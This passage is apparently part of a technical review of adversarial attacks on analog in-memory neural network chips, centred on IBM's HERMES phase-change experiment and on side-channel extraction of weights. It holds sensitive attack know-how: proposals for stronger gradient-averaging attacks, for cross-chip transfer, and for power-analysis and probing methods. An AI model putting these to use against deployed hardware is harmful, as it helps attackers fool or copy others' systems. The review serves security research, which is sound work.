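### Networks trained against attacks

All the networks so far had ordinary training. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, used GENIEx to test networks after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that PGD has altered. They trained 10-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, using training limits from 2/255 to 8/255, and emulated crossbars with factors 0.14 and 0.26.

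Adversarial training made the networks more sensitive to analog errors. On the worse crossbar, adversarially trained networks lost an average of 10.3 points of accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks. The largest loss was 20 points. Tao and colleagues traced the problem to the later layers, where the crossbar's errors were larger relative to the signal.

Under PGD attacks by an unaware attacker, the crossbars generally improved accuracy only if the attack's limit exceeded the limit used in training. A 10-layer network trained with a limit of 2/255 kept 69.42 per cent accuracy on digital hardware and 66.26 per cent on the worse crossbar when the attack had the same limit. When the attack's limit was 8/255, the network kept 16.2 per cent on digital hardware and 27.79 per cent on that crossbar. One exception was a 20-layer network trained with a limit of 6/255,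 which was slightly less accurate on both crossbars than on digital hardware even when the attack's limit was 8/255.

Training affected accuracy under attack far more than hardware did. Against attacks of 8/255, the ordinary 10-layer network had almost no accuracy on digital hardware or either crossbar. Adversarial training with a limit of 6/255 raised its accuracy on digital hardware to 37.69 per cent, and the worse crossbar added only another 4.51 points. The analog error can still affect which training limit is best. On the worse crossbar, a CIFAR-100 network trained with a limit of 2/255 did at least as well as those trained with higher limits against attacks of up to 6/255, because it lost less accuracy to the crossbar.

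Tao and colleagues then replaced the crossbar with Gaussian noise on each layer's output, with the same mean and spread as the crossbar's errors in that layer. The largest gain in accuracy under attack was 4.85 points, less than half the crossbar's 11.59 points. The total amount of error therefore does not explain the crossbar's effect. Unlike Gaussian noise, the crossbar's errors follow a pattern that depends on the inputs and weights. An attacker can learn a repeatable pattern, but Tao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the crossbar, so their gains apply only to an uninformed one.

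### Networks trained for faulty devices

Training for hardware faults can help too, even though it uses no adversarial images. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, by Joksas, Muñoz-González, Lupu and Mehonic, examines devices stuck in their low-conductance state. It simulates a small network with 32 hidden neurons that classifies pictures of clothing. The attacker used the single-step fast gradient sign method and assumed that every device worked.

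Without special training, stuck devices gave the network no clear advantage. With 10 or 20 per cent of devices stuck, accuracy started lower than on ideal hardware and became similar as the perturbation grew. The researchers then trained networks with a new random 20 per cent of devices switched off in every iteration. On faulty hardware, these networks were more accurate than those without special training, both with no attack and as the attack became stronger. Training with 20 per cent of devices switched off gave better results than training with 10 per cent, even on hardware with 10 per cent stuck.

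The likely cause, according to the study, is that random faults during training act like injected noise, which is known to make networks more robust. Because that benefit comes from the training, it does not show that faulty hardware hinders an attacker. Stuck devices also cause a fixed error, which regression on a chip's inputs and outputs would reveal. Reprogramming deployed chips often requires special equipment and may not be feasible, according to the study. If a chip cannot be reprogrammed, an attacker's knowledge of its faults would stay useful for as long as it is in service.

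### Attacks that exploit device variation

*VADER* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2021) used hardware errors to make adversarial images more effective, whereas the studies described so far treat these errors as an obstacle for the attacker. According to *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*, this first version worked entirely in software and treated every imperfection as a hard fault that fixes a weight at the largest or smallest value in its layer.

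*Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to devices with different distributions of variation. Its attack, VADER, uses a difference between gradients to find the pixels most sensitive to the hardware's variation, then amplifies the variation's effect there. To test whether the improvement came from knowledge of the hardware, Lv and colleagues gave PGD the same amplification step but used the gradient of the error-free network. VADER was more effective than this version of PGD.

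VADER's images fooled the network with device variation, but the error-free network still classified them correctly, so a defender who checks suspicious images on a digital copy would find nothing wrong. Roy and colleagues found the reverse, images that fool the digital network but not the crossbar. Both are possible because the fixed error moves the boundaries between classes, so an image between the old and new boundaries is classified differently on the two platforms. Some of an unaware attacker's images therefore fail on the hardware, while an attacker who knows the error can search for images that only the hardware misclassifies. VADER requires knowledge of the variation, though, which an attacker would first have to measure on a real chip.

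### Simulations with random noise

More recent simulators include the fluctuations that GENIEx leaves out. *XBTorch* (2026) introduces one that adds noise when it writes and reads conductances. In a demonstration on a simulated crossbar of 2,500 × 2,500 devices, this noise made neighbouring conductance levels overlap, which kept accuracy below the ideal even with the most precise converters. AIHWKIT also models programming noise, read noise and drift in phase-change memory.

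Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, used AIHWKIT to find out which images analog errors affect most. There was no attacker in their simulations. For each image, they measured how quickly the gradient of the loss changes nearby:

$$\mathrm{curv}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x L(x + hv_i, y) - \nabla_x L(x, y)\big\|_2.$$

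Each vᵢ is a random vector of ones and minus ones, the step h is 0.001, and n is 10. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by curvature and counted those that the digital network classified correctly but the simulated analog network did not. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this happened to 0.14 per cent of the images in the lowest-curvature group and 3.4 per cent in the highest. With 50 layers, the figures were 2.67 and 29.74 per cent.

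On ImageNet, the 50-layer network failed on more than 97 per cent of images even in the lowest group. The operator of a real chip would normally retrain the network or compensate for drift. Sharma and colleagues did neither, so the CIFAR-10 results are more informative.

An attacker with a leaked copy of the trained model could use curvature to pick out the most fragile images without touching the chip. But the gradient also changes fastest around these images, so a gradient computed from slightly wrong activations is probably least reliable there. Some of these images may also count as successes only because of read noise. Reporting the success rate separately for each curvature group would show how much these images contribute to the total.

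Lammie and colleagues repeated Roy and colleagues' comparison under more realistic conditions, using their model of phase-change memory, which adds fresh noise at every read. They then attacked the physical chip.

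## The hardware experiment: attacking a phase-change memory chip in the loop

Lammie and colleagues at IBM Research say they were the first to test on a phase-change chip whether analog noise protects a neural network from adversarial inputs. They published the study in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. In its most demanding test, the attacker had full access to the HERMES chip. Attacks with this access succeeded more often than attacks prepared on a computer model of the chip, but less often than the same kind of attack on a simulated digital accelerator.

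The chip therefore kept some protection even against an attacker who could measure it. But each step of the attack used the gradient from a single noisy pass, so an attacker who averaged the gradient over several passes would probably have done better.

### One network on five platforms

Lammie and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then retrained it with Gaussian noise on the weights, using a standard deviation of 0.08 that they took from hardware measurements. They compared five platforms:

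| Platform | Weights | Accuracy without an attack | Platform used to compute the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | original | 88.42% | same |
| Software | retrained | 87.80% | same |
| Simulated digital accelerator | retrained, rounded to 4 bits | 86.56% | same |
| Chip model | retrained | 84.85% | same |
| HERMES chip | retrained | 84.31% | chip model |

*The main comparison of Lammie and colleagues.*

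The digital accelerator had 8-bit activations and gave the same output every time for a given input. It is a better baseline than the original software network because it used the same retrained network as the chip, so hardware-aware training cannot explain a difference between the two.

Lammie and colleagues tested projected gradient descent (PGD) and two attacks that use no gradients, the Square Attack and OnePixel. They varied the number of iterations and the size of the alteration for each attack. They inspected altered images by eye and excluded settings that changed what an image showed. To compare platforms, they plotted the adversarial success rate (ASR) along a diagonal of these settings, from few iterations and small alterations to many iterations and large ones.

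All three attacks succeeded most often on the original network. Retraining made the network harder to attack, rounding the weights to 4 bits made it harder still, and the attacks succeeded least often on the chip. The success rates on the chip agreed well with those on the model of the chip.

Without an attack, the chip misclassified 2.25 per cent more of the images than the digital accelerator did, and these were probably fragile images that an attacker would have fooled easily. The ASR leaves them out, which makes the chip look more robust, but only slightly. If the digital accelerator's ASR were 60 per cent, removing that many easily fooled images would lower it to 59 per cent. (This and the other calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

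Read noise has the opposite effect and raises the ASR. The experimenters could measure this by classifying every unaltered image twice and counting how often a correct answer became wrong. Subtracting that rate from the ASR would make the comparison with the digital accelerator fairer.

Lammie and colleagues also tested two other networks in simulation, but not on the physical chip. One was a RoBERTa language model with about 125 million parameters, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The other was an image classifier for the 10,000 plant and animal species in the iNaturalist 2021 dataset. For both networks, attacks succeeded least often on the chip model.

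### The attack in order

For the white-box attack with full access, Lammie and colleagues used PGD and computed the adversarial images on the chip itself. The procedure had six steps:

1. They programmed the retrained weights into the chip, after tuning the input range of every crossbar and the conductance range of every column.
2. They performed 2,000 matrix-vector multiplications on each crossbar, with random inputs from a clipped Gaussian distribution, and fitted surrogate weights to the measured outputs.
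3. They ran the current version of an image through the chip and recorded the input to every layer and the final class scores.
4. They built a proxy network on a digital computer, with the same layers as the network on the chip, and filled it with the surrogate weights and the recorded values.
5. They used the proxy network to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
6. They changed the image by one PGD step and returned to the third step.

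The proxy network is needed because PyTorch, the software that computes the gradients, can only work backward through calculations it has carried out itself, and the multiplications were carried out on the chip. Lammie and colleagues therefore passed random numbers through the proxy network so that PyTorch would record the sequence of operations. They then replaced the stored layer inputs, weights and class scores with the values from the chip. The resulting gradient combines the chip's own forward pass with an idealised backward pass, as Wright and colleagues did for training.

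The surrogate weights may not have been ideal for natural images. About half the values in a Gaussian input are negative, but a layer that follows a rectifier receives only zeros and positive numbers. This mismatch may matter, since natural images gave the better estimate on Filippeschi and colleagues' chip. An attacker could check this on HERMES by testing how well the surrogate weights predict the outputs recorded during the attack.

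It is also unclear how much the surrogate weights helped. The attack with full access differed from the attack on the chip model in two ways, using fitted weights and using layer inputs recorded on the chip. Lammie and colleagues report no attack that combined the recorded inputs with the target weights. In the earlier ten-layer calculation for 4-bit programming, recording the layer inputs raised the remaining effect of the attack from 24 to 84 per cent, so better weights could add at most 16 points. Most of the improvement on the chip may therefore have come from the recorded inputs. If so, an attacker could skip the second step and lose little of the attack's effect.

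### Why the attack covered only 1,000 images

The software that runs HERMES normally keeps all the crossbars busy by having each layer process one image while the layer before it processes the next. PGD breaks this pattern because each new version of an image depends on the gradient of the previous one. Each step must wait until the image has passed through every layer and the digital computer has finished the backward pass.

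This made the attack slow, so Lammie and colleagues restricted it to 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, 100 from each class, and used the same images in all related experiments.

However, each version of an image depends only on earlier versions of that same image. An attacker could therefore keep the pipeline full by working on many images at once, so that the chip processes a second image while the computer calculates the gradient for the first. Lammie and colleagues generated their attacks one image at a time, so the limit of 1,000 images is at least partly a result of their procedure. An attacker who worked on several images at once could cover more in the same time.

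A smaller test set makes the results less precise. At the chip's accuracy, about 843 of the 1,000 images count towards the ASR. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Lammie and colleagues repeated each evaluation ten times, which averages out the chip's noise but not the error from the choice of images. Using the same images on every platform helps more, because an unusually fragile selection would raise the success rate on all of them.

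The conductances also drift during a long attack, so the attacker has to re-estimate the weights periodically. Lammie and colleagues do not report how often they did so. During the evaluation, they alternated altered images with their unaltered versions so that drift affected both about equally.

Re-estimating the weights takes few reads compared with the attack. A full-resolution layer's crossbar is read 1,024 times per forward pass, so attacking 1,000 images with ten steps each takes about 10 million reads. An estimate takes 2,000, roughly as many as two forward passes. In a later layer with 8 × 8 positions, an estimate takes as many reads as 31 forward passes. An attacker could therefore repeat the estimate every few hundred forward passes without slowing the attack much.

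### Success on the physical chip

When tested on the chip, PGD with full access succeeded more often than PGD computed on the chip model. This is expected in theory, because only the attack with full access had information about the chip's own programming errors. Lammie and colleagues also found that attacks computed and tested on the chip model were slightly less effective than attacks computed and tested on the chip.

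All of these attacks succeeded less often than attacks on the digital accelerator, for several possible reasons. The surrogate weights still contained errors, and fresh noise disturbed the layer inputs and class scores used to compute each gradient. The chip could also classify a well-made adversarial image correctly on some reads.

Noise turns some near misses into successes as well as some narrow successes into failures, so it does not always favour the defender. A weak attack leaves more images just short of the decision boundary than just past it, so noise may raise its success rate. Noise mainly causes failures when the attack is strong, because most images are then past the boundary.

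OnePixel produced the same overall pattern as PGD. It doesn't use gradients, so errors in the surrogate weights cannot explain why it succeeded less often on the chip. Lammie and colleagues included gradient-free attacks because a defence that only hides gradients should not stop them.

Noise also interferes with a search that relies on class scores. If OnePixel's 400 candidates are equally good and each is evaluated once, the best measured score will be about three standard deviations of the noise better than that candidate's true score. The attacker may then keep a candidate that scored well by chance and discard a better one. Evaluating the leading candidates several times would correct many of these mistakes. The failure of a simple OnePixel attack therefore does not prove that the chip has few adversarial images.

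### An attack without averaging

In their methods section, Lammie and colleagues describe one forward pass for each gradient and no averaging over repeated reads. The 2,000 multiplications reduce noise in the surrogate weights but not in the forward pass. Expectation over transformation would address that noise, for example by using ten forward passes before each step.

PGD does some averaging by itself, because noise that misdirects one step may cancel in the next, but this takes more steps. If noise leaves the sign of a pixel's gradient correct 60 per cent of the time, the pixel moves the right way on about six steps out of ten and the wrong way on four, a net gain of two steps. It then needs about 40 steps, instead of eight, to reach a limit eight steps away.

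The comparison by Lammie and colleagues may therefore disadvantage an attacker who uses noisy hardware. Along their diagonal, small alterations are paired with few iterations, so the attacker has the fewest iterations to average out noise where the limit on alterations is tightest. Lammie and colleagues also left the attack software's other settings at their defaults, and they set the upper limits by inspecting images rather than by checking that the attack had stopped improving. Once PGD has reached its alteration limit, more steps cannot make the image look more altered, so inspecting the images gives no reason to stop adding steps.

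Results from software defences suggest that the difference could be large. On larger photographs, the long, low-variance attack of Sitawarin and colleagues was far more effective against a random defence than standard averaging. An analog chip is a different kind of random system, but a weak attack could overstate its robustness just as much.

With ten reads per step, the earlier example would need 100 million reads of a full-resolution layer instead of 10 million. This would be a serious burden for researchers who want to attack a thousand images, but an attacker may need only one. Attacking one image with 100 steps and ten reads per step takes 1,000 forward passes, a tenth of the number needed to attack 1,000 images with ten steps and one read per step.

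An attack with averaging would also help show how much of the robustness on HERMES comes from gradient obfuscation, which Bhattacharjee and Panda proposed as the cause in their simulated crossbars. If the success rate rose to the digital accelerator's level as the number of reads increased, gradient obfuscation would explain all of the robustness. If it levelled off below that, the rest would have to come from noise in the chip's outputs or some other change in the network.

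### Output noise and weight noise

Lammie and colleagues used the chip model to find out which kind of noise protects the network. Each version kept the rounding at the converters and had only one source of random noise, either on the weights or on the crossbar outputs. The noise was either drawn once and kept fixed or redrawn for every batch of images. An automatic search over 100 trials set the size of the noise so that each version lost the same amount of accuracy.

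| Noise | 1% loss | 2.5% loss | 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, one-time | 0.279 | 0.351 | 0.389 | 0.470 | 0.631 |
| Output, repeated | 0.285 | 0.349 | 0.410 | 0.493 | 0.665 |
| Weights, one-time | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.123 | 0.166 | 0.252 |
| Weights, repeated | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.240 |

*Standard deviation of the noise that causes a given loss of accuracy on unaltered images, according to Lammie and colleagues. Output and weight noise act on different quantities, so their sizes are not directly comparable.*

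At equal accuracy loss, output noise protected the network better than weight noise against all three attacks. The full chip model and the physical chip, which have both kinds of noise, fell between the two in robustness. To match the chip model and the chip, weight noise alone needed a standard deviation of at least 0.125, which lowers accuracy by 5 per cent. The chip model lost only 3.57 points and the chip 4.11.

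In a further simulation, Lammie and colleagues mixed the two kinds of noise while keeping the accuracy loss near 5 per cent. The overall success of PGD rose roughly linearly with the proportion of weight noise.

They suggest that output noise protects better because its size does not depend on the input. From the mixed results, they conclude that the type of noise (whether its effect depends on the input) and its size matter most, while its location and whether it recurs hardly matter. But the experiment cannot separate type from location, because all of the weight noise depended on the input and none of the output noise did. Testing output noise that grows with the input would show which property is responsible for the better protection.

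The advantage of output noise also says something about the attacker's problem. If a crossbar adds a random vector ξ to its output, then

$$z = Wx + \xi, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = W.$$

The derivative of this layer does not contain the noise. If the only noise is on the output, an attacker who has the target weights has the right weights for the backward pass, so fitting surrogate weights does not help. The noise still hurts the attack by changing which rectifiers are on, disturbing the class scores and making the final answer random. Averaging over reads can reduce the first two effects if each read has new noise.

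So the attack on the chip did little to counter the kind of noise that was more protective in these simulations, which makes the lack of averaging more important. This also weakens the suggestion by Lammie and colleagues that designers of future accelerators could add such noise on purpose as a low-overhead defence, because Athalye and colleagues used averaging to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a comparable software defence.

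Using noise to gain robustness may also reduce accuracy more than it seems. When Lammie and colleagues used weight noise that lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2.5 per cent, the network gained some robustness, but much less than the chip had. They expect a similar pattern for output noise but did not test it at these levels.

### One-time noise that the attacker may not have known

Most surprisingly, one-time noise protected the network in these simulations about as well as repeated noise. One-time noise is a fixed error, so an attacker who knows it can treat the network as an ordinary deterministic one with slightly different weights and compute its gradients exactly. There is no obvious reason for such a network to be much harder to attack than the digital accelerator.

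The result makes sense if the attacker did not know the error. Suppose the experimenters computed the adversarial images with one random draw of the noise and tested them with another. The average success rate over many draws would then be almost the same for both kinds of noise, because it depends on the noise's distribution, not on how long each draw lasts. One-time noise would only make the results vary more between runs.

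Without an attack, Lammie and colleagues found that average accuracy over 1,000 repetitions was about the same for one-time and repeated noise, but varied more with one-time noise. This variation shows that they drew new one-time noise for each repetition. They also repeated the attack evaluations ten times. If they drew new noise for those repetitions too but reused the same adversarial images, the attacker did not have the noise draw used in the test.

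The paper does not state whether the attacker and the evaluation used the same draw of the programming noise. Its general rule was to compute and test each attack on the same platform, but a single platform can include different draws. Separate draws are more likely because the success rates were equal. If the draws were separate, the simulation would show that programming noise protects against an attacker who knows only the noise's statistics, but not that the protection remains after the attacker has measured the chip.

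In simulations where the attacker knew the chip's fixed errors, however, those errors gave no protection. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021) simulated chips whose converters had constant offsets. Their attacker ran the forward pass on the simulated chip and the backward pass in software, as Lammie and colleagues later did on HERMES. The attacked chip's accuracy fell to zero in all eight configurations.

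Lv and colleagues assumed that the attacker could locate the deviating devices with a hardware test. With this knowledge, their attack, VADER, succeeded on nearly 100 per cent of images, even against adversarially trained networks. This figure is not directly comparable with the ASR on HERMES, because Lv and colleagues also counted images that the network misclassified without an attack. It is more informative to compare VADER with the version that ignored the hardware, which did only slightly better than ordinary PGD.

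Repeating the simulation of one-time noise, with the attacker computing each adversarial image on a network that has the same errors as the one used for evaluation, would settle the question. If the success rate rose to about the level of the digital accelerator, it would show that whether noise recurs matters a great deal to an attacker with access to the chip.

### A day and a week of drift

Lammie and colleagues also used the chip model to simulate how drift changes the network's robustness. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.06 per cent immediately after programming to 83.71 per cent after a day and 80.87 per cent after a week. Robustness tended to increase over the same period. The largest change came during the first day, although the results varied between the three attacks.

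This fits logarithmic drift, but accuracy followed a different pattern. It fell by 3.35 points on the first day and by another 2.84 points over the next six days, although the conductances drift far less over those six days than on the first. A network may tolerate small weight errors, then lose accuracy quickly once they exceed the errors present during training.

The starting accuracy is 2.2 points higher than the 84.85 per cent that Lammie and colleagues report for the chip model elsewhere. After a day of drift, the simulated chip is only about one point less accurate than that model. The two sets of simulations therefore probably used different noise settings, and it would be unwise to treat their success rates as one continuous series.

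As the chip ages, the network gains robustness but loses too much accuracy for this to be a benefit. After a week, it makes about six more mistakes per hundred unaltered images, a larger drop in accuracy than the one between the original software network and the chip. An operator would normally recalibrate or reprogram the chip before accepting that loss. Drift should also protect the network mainly against an attacker who has an old estimate of the weights and cannot get a new one.

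### From one chip to another

The results of Lammie and colleagues show that adversarial inputs are less specific to one analog chip than their paper argues. In the main comparison, they computed every adversarial image for the physical chip on the chip model, which did not contain the chip's individual errors. These images succeeded about as often on the chip as on the model. An attacker could therefore compute images on the model and expect them to succeed about as often on other HERMES chips with the same trained network, at least if those chips behave like the one tested.

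Full access raised the success rate on the chip beyond this level. Some of the additional success probably depends on the chip's own errors and would disappear on another chip, while the rest should carry over. The relative size of the two parts is unknown because Lammie and colleagues report no test on a second chip. As of October 2026, no replication of their experiment or reply to it appears to have been published.

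The simulations by Huang and colleagues did include a second chip. Each simulated chip had its own converter offsets, and a short round of retraining adapted the weights to them. The attack was that of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest alteration that causes a mistake. Huang and colleagues tested the altered CIFAR-10 images on a target chip and compared three sources for them:

| Source of the adversarial images | VGG-8 | DenseNet-40 |
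|---|---|---|
| Original software network | 74–75% | 83–86% |
| Software copy of the target chip's weights, without its offsets | 51–83% | 85–90% |
| Another chip, attacked in the loop | 62–65% | 85–87% |

*Accuracy that remained on the target chip in the simulations of Huang and colleagues, over four converter designs. Without an attack, accuracy was 89 to 92 per cent.*

The method that reduced the attacked chip to zero accuracy left a second chip with 62 to 65 per cent for one network and 85 to 87 per cent for the other. This is weaker evidence that adversarial inputs are specific to one chip than it first appears, because the conditions made transfer unusually difficult. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images end up close to a class boundary, like those of the Square Attack in Roy and colleagues' simulations, and a slight difference between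 chips can restore the correct classification.

The separate retraining is another obstacle to the transfer, because it gave the two chips different target weights as well as different hardware errors. The offsets became much smaller across the four converter designs, but accuracy under the transferred attack on VGG-8 barely changed, so the size of the hardware errors does not seem to have limited the transfer. Two chips programmed with the same weights, as in an ordinary product line, should be more alike.

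The middle row of the table shows that reading the stored weights is not always enough, and that an attacker should also estimate constant errors at the crossbar's output. With the largest offsets, images based on a software copy of the target's own weights left VGG-8 with 83 per cent accuracy, while images from a different chip left 62 per cent. The retrained weights only worked properly together with the offsets, so a software copy without the offsets was a poor model of the chip. On the design with the smallest offsets, the software copy was the better source, leaving 51 per cent accuracy compared with 64 per cent for the other chip.

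A direct test on hardware would require two HERMES chips with the same target weights. The experimenters would compute PGD images with full access to one chip, run them on both, and compare the second chip's results with those for images computed from the chip model. They could also compute images by averaging the gradients from several chips, then test them on a chip they had not used. An attacker who wanted to fool a whole product line would probably average gradients in the same way.

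## Extraction experiments: what can be measured from outside the chip

An outsider who cannot read a chip's signals through its own software, as Lammie and colleagues did, may try a side channel, a physical quantity such as power consumption that varies with the data inside the chip. In simulations, researchers have recovered every weight of a digital in-memory design this way. For analog crossbars, simulated attacks have recovered the network's layout and some sums of weights. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a recovery of the individual weights of a physical analog crossbar from power measurements alone. (Calculations in this section without a named source are original.)

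### Exact weights from a digital adder tree

In *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024) claim to recover 100 per cent of the weights of a digital in-memory design. The design stores 4-bit weights in SRAM, the fast memory used in processors. Each unit multiplies 256 weights by one input bit each. An adder tree then adds the products in pairs, adds those sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains.

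The attack works because a digital circuit uses energy when its bits switch. If the inputs let only one weight reach the adder tree, the power depends mainly on how many of that weight's four bits are 1. Mir and colleagues sorted the power traces by similarity into five groups, one for each possible number of 1s from zero to four. At this stage they could identify only weights of 0 and 15 exactly, because each of the other groups contains four or six possible values.

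To distinguish weights with the same number of 1s in binary, the attackers added a known weight to the unknown one. For example, 7, 11, 13 and 14 all have three 1s. Adding 1 turns them into 8, 12, 14 and 15, which have one, two, three and four 1s, so the power measured for the sum identifies the original weight.

Mir and colleagues did all of this in simulation. They produced a detailed circuit description of the adder tree for a 40-nanometre process and used it to calculate the tree's power consumption, without noise. They expect the attack to work despite noise because the groups were so distinct, but they did not test this. Their attacker could also set every input of the unit directly, whereas an attacker who controls only the image can directly set only the first layer's inputs. The design they modelled has 64 units, each with its own adder tree. If all the units run at once, a measurement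 of total power combines the activity of 64 weights.

Even so, a digital adder tree is a much easier target than an analog crossbar. The attacker only has to choose between a few possible values, and averaging soon makes that choice reliable. If the noise in one trace is as large as the difference between neighbouring groups, an attacker using a single trace will put more than half of the weights in the wrong group. With the average of 100 traces, the attacker will misplace fewer than one in a million. For an analog device, averaging 100 reads still leaves a tenth of the read noise in the estimate.

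The recovered digital weights are also the same on every chip that runs the network, and they don't drift. On an analog chip, an attacker who already has the trained model is looking for small deviations from known values. A measurement that distinguishes 16 levels has steps of almost 7 per cent of the range, too coarse to find programming errors of a few per cent. Mir and colleagues cite work by Read and colleagues, who reported 99 per cent accuracy in recovering weights from non-volatile memory by analysing the light that the circuits emit. If that accuracy refers to discrete levels, the method may copy a network well without revealing a particular chip's errors.

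### The layout of an analog network

In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) simulated the power consumption of analog tiles with 128 × 128 resistive memory devices. They recovered the architecture, but not the weights, of LeNet, a small classifier with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The network occupied 23 tiles.

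Tiles that start at the same time belong to the same layer. A tile that performs many multiplications per image belongs to a convolutional layer, while a fully connected layer needs only one. Columns share analog-to-digital converters, so the number of outputs can be calculated from the conversion time. In a full tile, each of the four converters runs 16 times. In one partly filled tile they ran only 12 times, so the network used 96 of its 128 columns. With three full tiles, that makes 480 columns, or 120 outputs at four columns per weight.

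Wang and colleagues estimated the size of the convolution filters from the average power, which grows with the number of rows in use. A rough estimate of the row count is enough. The second layer has six input channels and 5 × 5 filters, so it fills 150 rows. Filters of 4 × 4 would fill 96 rows and filters of 6 × 6 would fill 216, so any estimate between 122 and 181 rows gives the correct filter size.

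An attacker who has the trained model already knows its architecture and would mainly learn which tiles hold which layer. An attacker without the model could use the architecture to build a proxy network, but would still need all the weights. LeNet is also a simple case, since it lacks the shortcut connections of the ResNets used in most of the robustness studies.

The attack requires considerable access. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the tile size and the converters, controls the chip's inputs, can hold back each image until the chip has finished the previous one, and can measure every tile's power separately. They suggest measuring the power with electromagnetic probes, which can resolve less than a millimetre. One published tile of this size measures 0.5 × 0.5 millimetres. They also suggest that the attacker could etch away the chip's protective layer and probe the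 power lines directly, as other researchers have done with magnetic memory that ran an encryption algorithm.

They also tested how much noise the attack tolerates.

| Samples per second | No noise | 1 mW | 2 mW | 3 mW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | partly fails |
| 1 billion | succeeds | succeeds | partly fails | partly fails |
| 500 million | succeeds | partly fails | fails | fails |
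| 200 million | partly fails | fails | fails | fails |

*Recovery of layer widths from converter timing in the simulations of Wang and colleagues, by standard deviation of the noise. "Partly fails" means that it fails for fully connected layers.*

Commercial oscilloscopes sample much faster than this, at up to 256 billion samples per second. The attack fails first on fully connected layers because each performs a single multiplication, which gives the attacker only one chance to recognise the pattern. A designer can hide the layer widths by making the converters in partly filled tiles run as long as those in full ones, but this takes more time and energy. A chip with a separate converter for every column would not reveal the widths through this timing.

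### Sums of weights from the supply current

Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks with Power Consumption*, examined what the total current through a crossbar reveals about its weights. The positive and negative devices both draw current, so the total is

$$i_{total} = \sum_j v_j \sum_i \big(G^+_{ij} + G^-_{ij}\big).$$

If the unused device of each pair has near-zero conductance, the current through one input line is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on that line. In the earlier two-by-two example, the devices on the second input line have conductances of 30 and 38 microsiemens, so applying 0.1 volts to that line alone draws 6.8 microamperes. The attacker learns that the absolute weights add up to 0.68, but not the individual weights, −0.3 and 0.38.

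These sums indicate which inputs matter most on average. In Merkel's simulations of ideal single-layer networks, their correlation with the average size of the loss gradient was 0.92 or higher for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 0.87 or higher for CIFAR-10. For individual images, the correlation fell to between 0.52 and 0.70 on MNIST and between 0.26 and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Attacking the pixel with the largest sum worked better than attacking a random pixel. But an attacker can't determine from the sums whether to make a pixel brighter or darker, and has to guess. Attacks on several pixels at once tended to be less successful because all the guesses had to be right.

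Merkel then also gave the attacker the outputs and trained substitute networks with and without the current measurements. On MNIST, the current measurements made attacks up to about 20 percentage points more effective when the attacker saw the full output. The benefit dropped sharply once there were more queries than inputs (784), because the outputs alone then determine the weights of a noise-free linear layer. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was at most about 6 points and mostly not statistically significant.

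The supply current is little help to someone who can already record a tile's outputs. Each read of a 256 × 256 tile gives 256 outputs, and the current adds only one more measurement. Someone who has only the current can learn 256 sums, which are too few to determine the tile's 65,536 weights.

### The cost of measuring every tile's outputs

Estimating all the deployed weights by regression requires the outputs of each tile, but the attacker may not have to measure the inputs separately. The first layer's input is the image. Digital steps such as scaling and the rectifier turn each layer's outputs into the next layer's input, and an attacker who has the trained model may know these steps.

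In the converter that Wang and colleagues modelled, the switching energy depends on the output value, so the outputs affect power consumption. They used only the timing of the conversions, but the same power traces should also contain some information about these values. Several converters run at once, however, so a trace of the whole tile mixes their outputs.

Noise alone would not rule out such an attack, because the weights stay in place and the attacker can repeat the measurement. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026), a proposal for more robust in-memory chips, attributes the greater risk of power leakage in these designs to stationary weights and deterministic execution. If outputs inferred from power were ten times as noisy as the chip's own outputs, the attacker would need about 175,000 reads to match the accuracy of 2,000 direct reads. A full-resolution convolutional layer performs that many multiplications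 on about 170 images, although the attacker would need more images if the inputs were natural.

The harder problem is separating hundreds of outputs per tile, across dozens of tiles, from a few mixed signals. Errors in the inferred outputs would also bias the regression for the next layer, which takes those outputs as inputs, just as a noisy probe would. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of attacks on brain-inspired and in-memory hardware, calls for tests of side-channel risks on hardware under realistic device conditions. Such tests could show how well the outputs can be separated.

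### An optical layer that nobody can read directly

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, deliberately gave one layer of a network weights that nobody knows. Their optical co-processor, from the company LightOn, encodes an input of zeros and ones in light, scatters the light in a random material and measures the brightness at many points:

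$$y = |Ux|^2.$$

U is a fixed matrix of random complex numbers, determined by the material. Backpropagation cannot pass through this layer, so the researchers used direct feedback alignment, which trains the layers before it with a random projection of the error at the network's output.

The optical layer removes two advantages that an attacker has against a crossbar. The first is the target weights. A leaked copy of a crossbar's trained model is usually within a few per cent of the deployed weights, but no file contains U. The second is the linearity that lets least squares recover a crossbar's weights. A brightness measurement loses the phase of the light, and one output is

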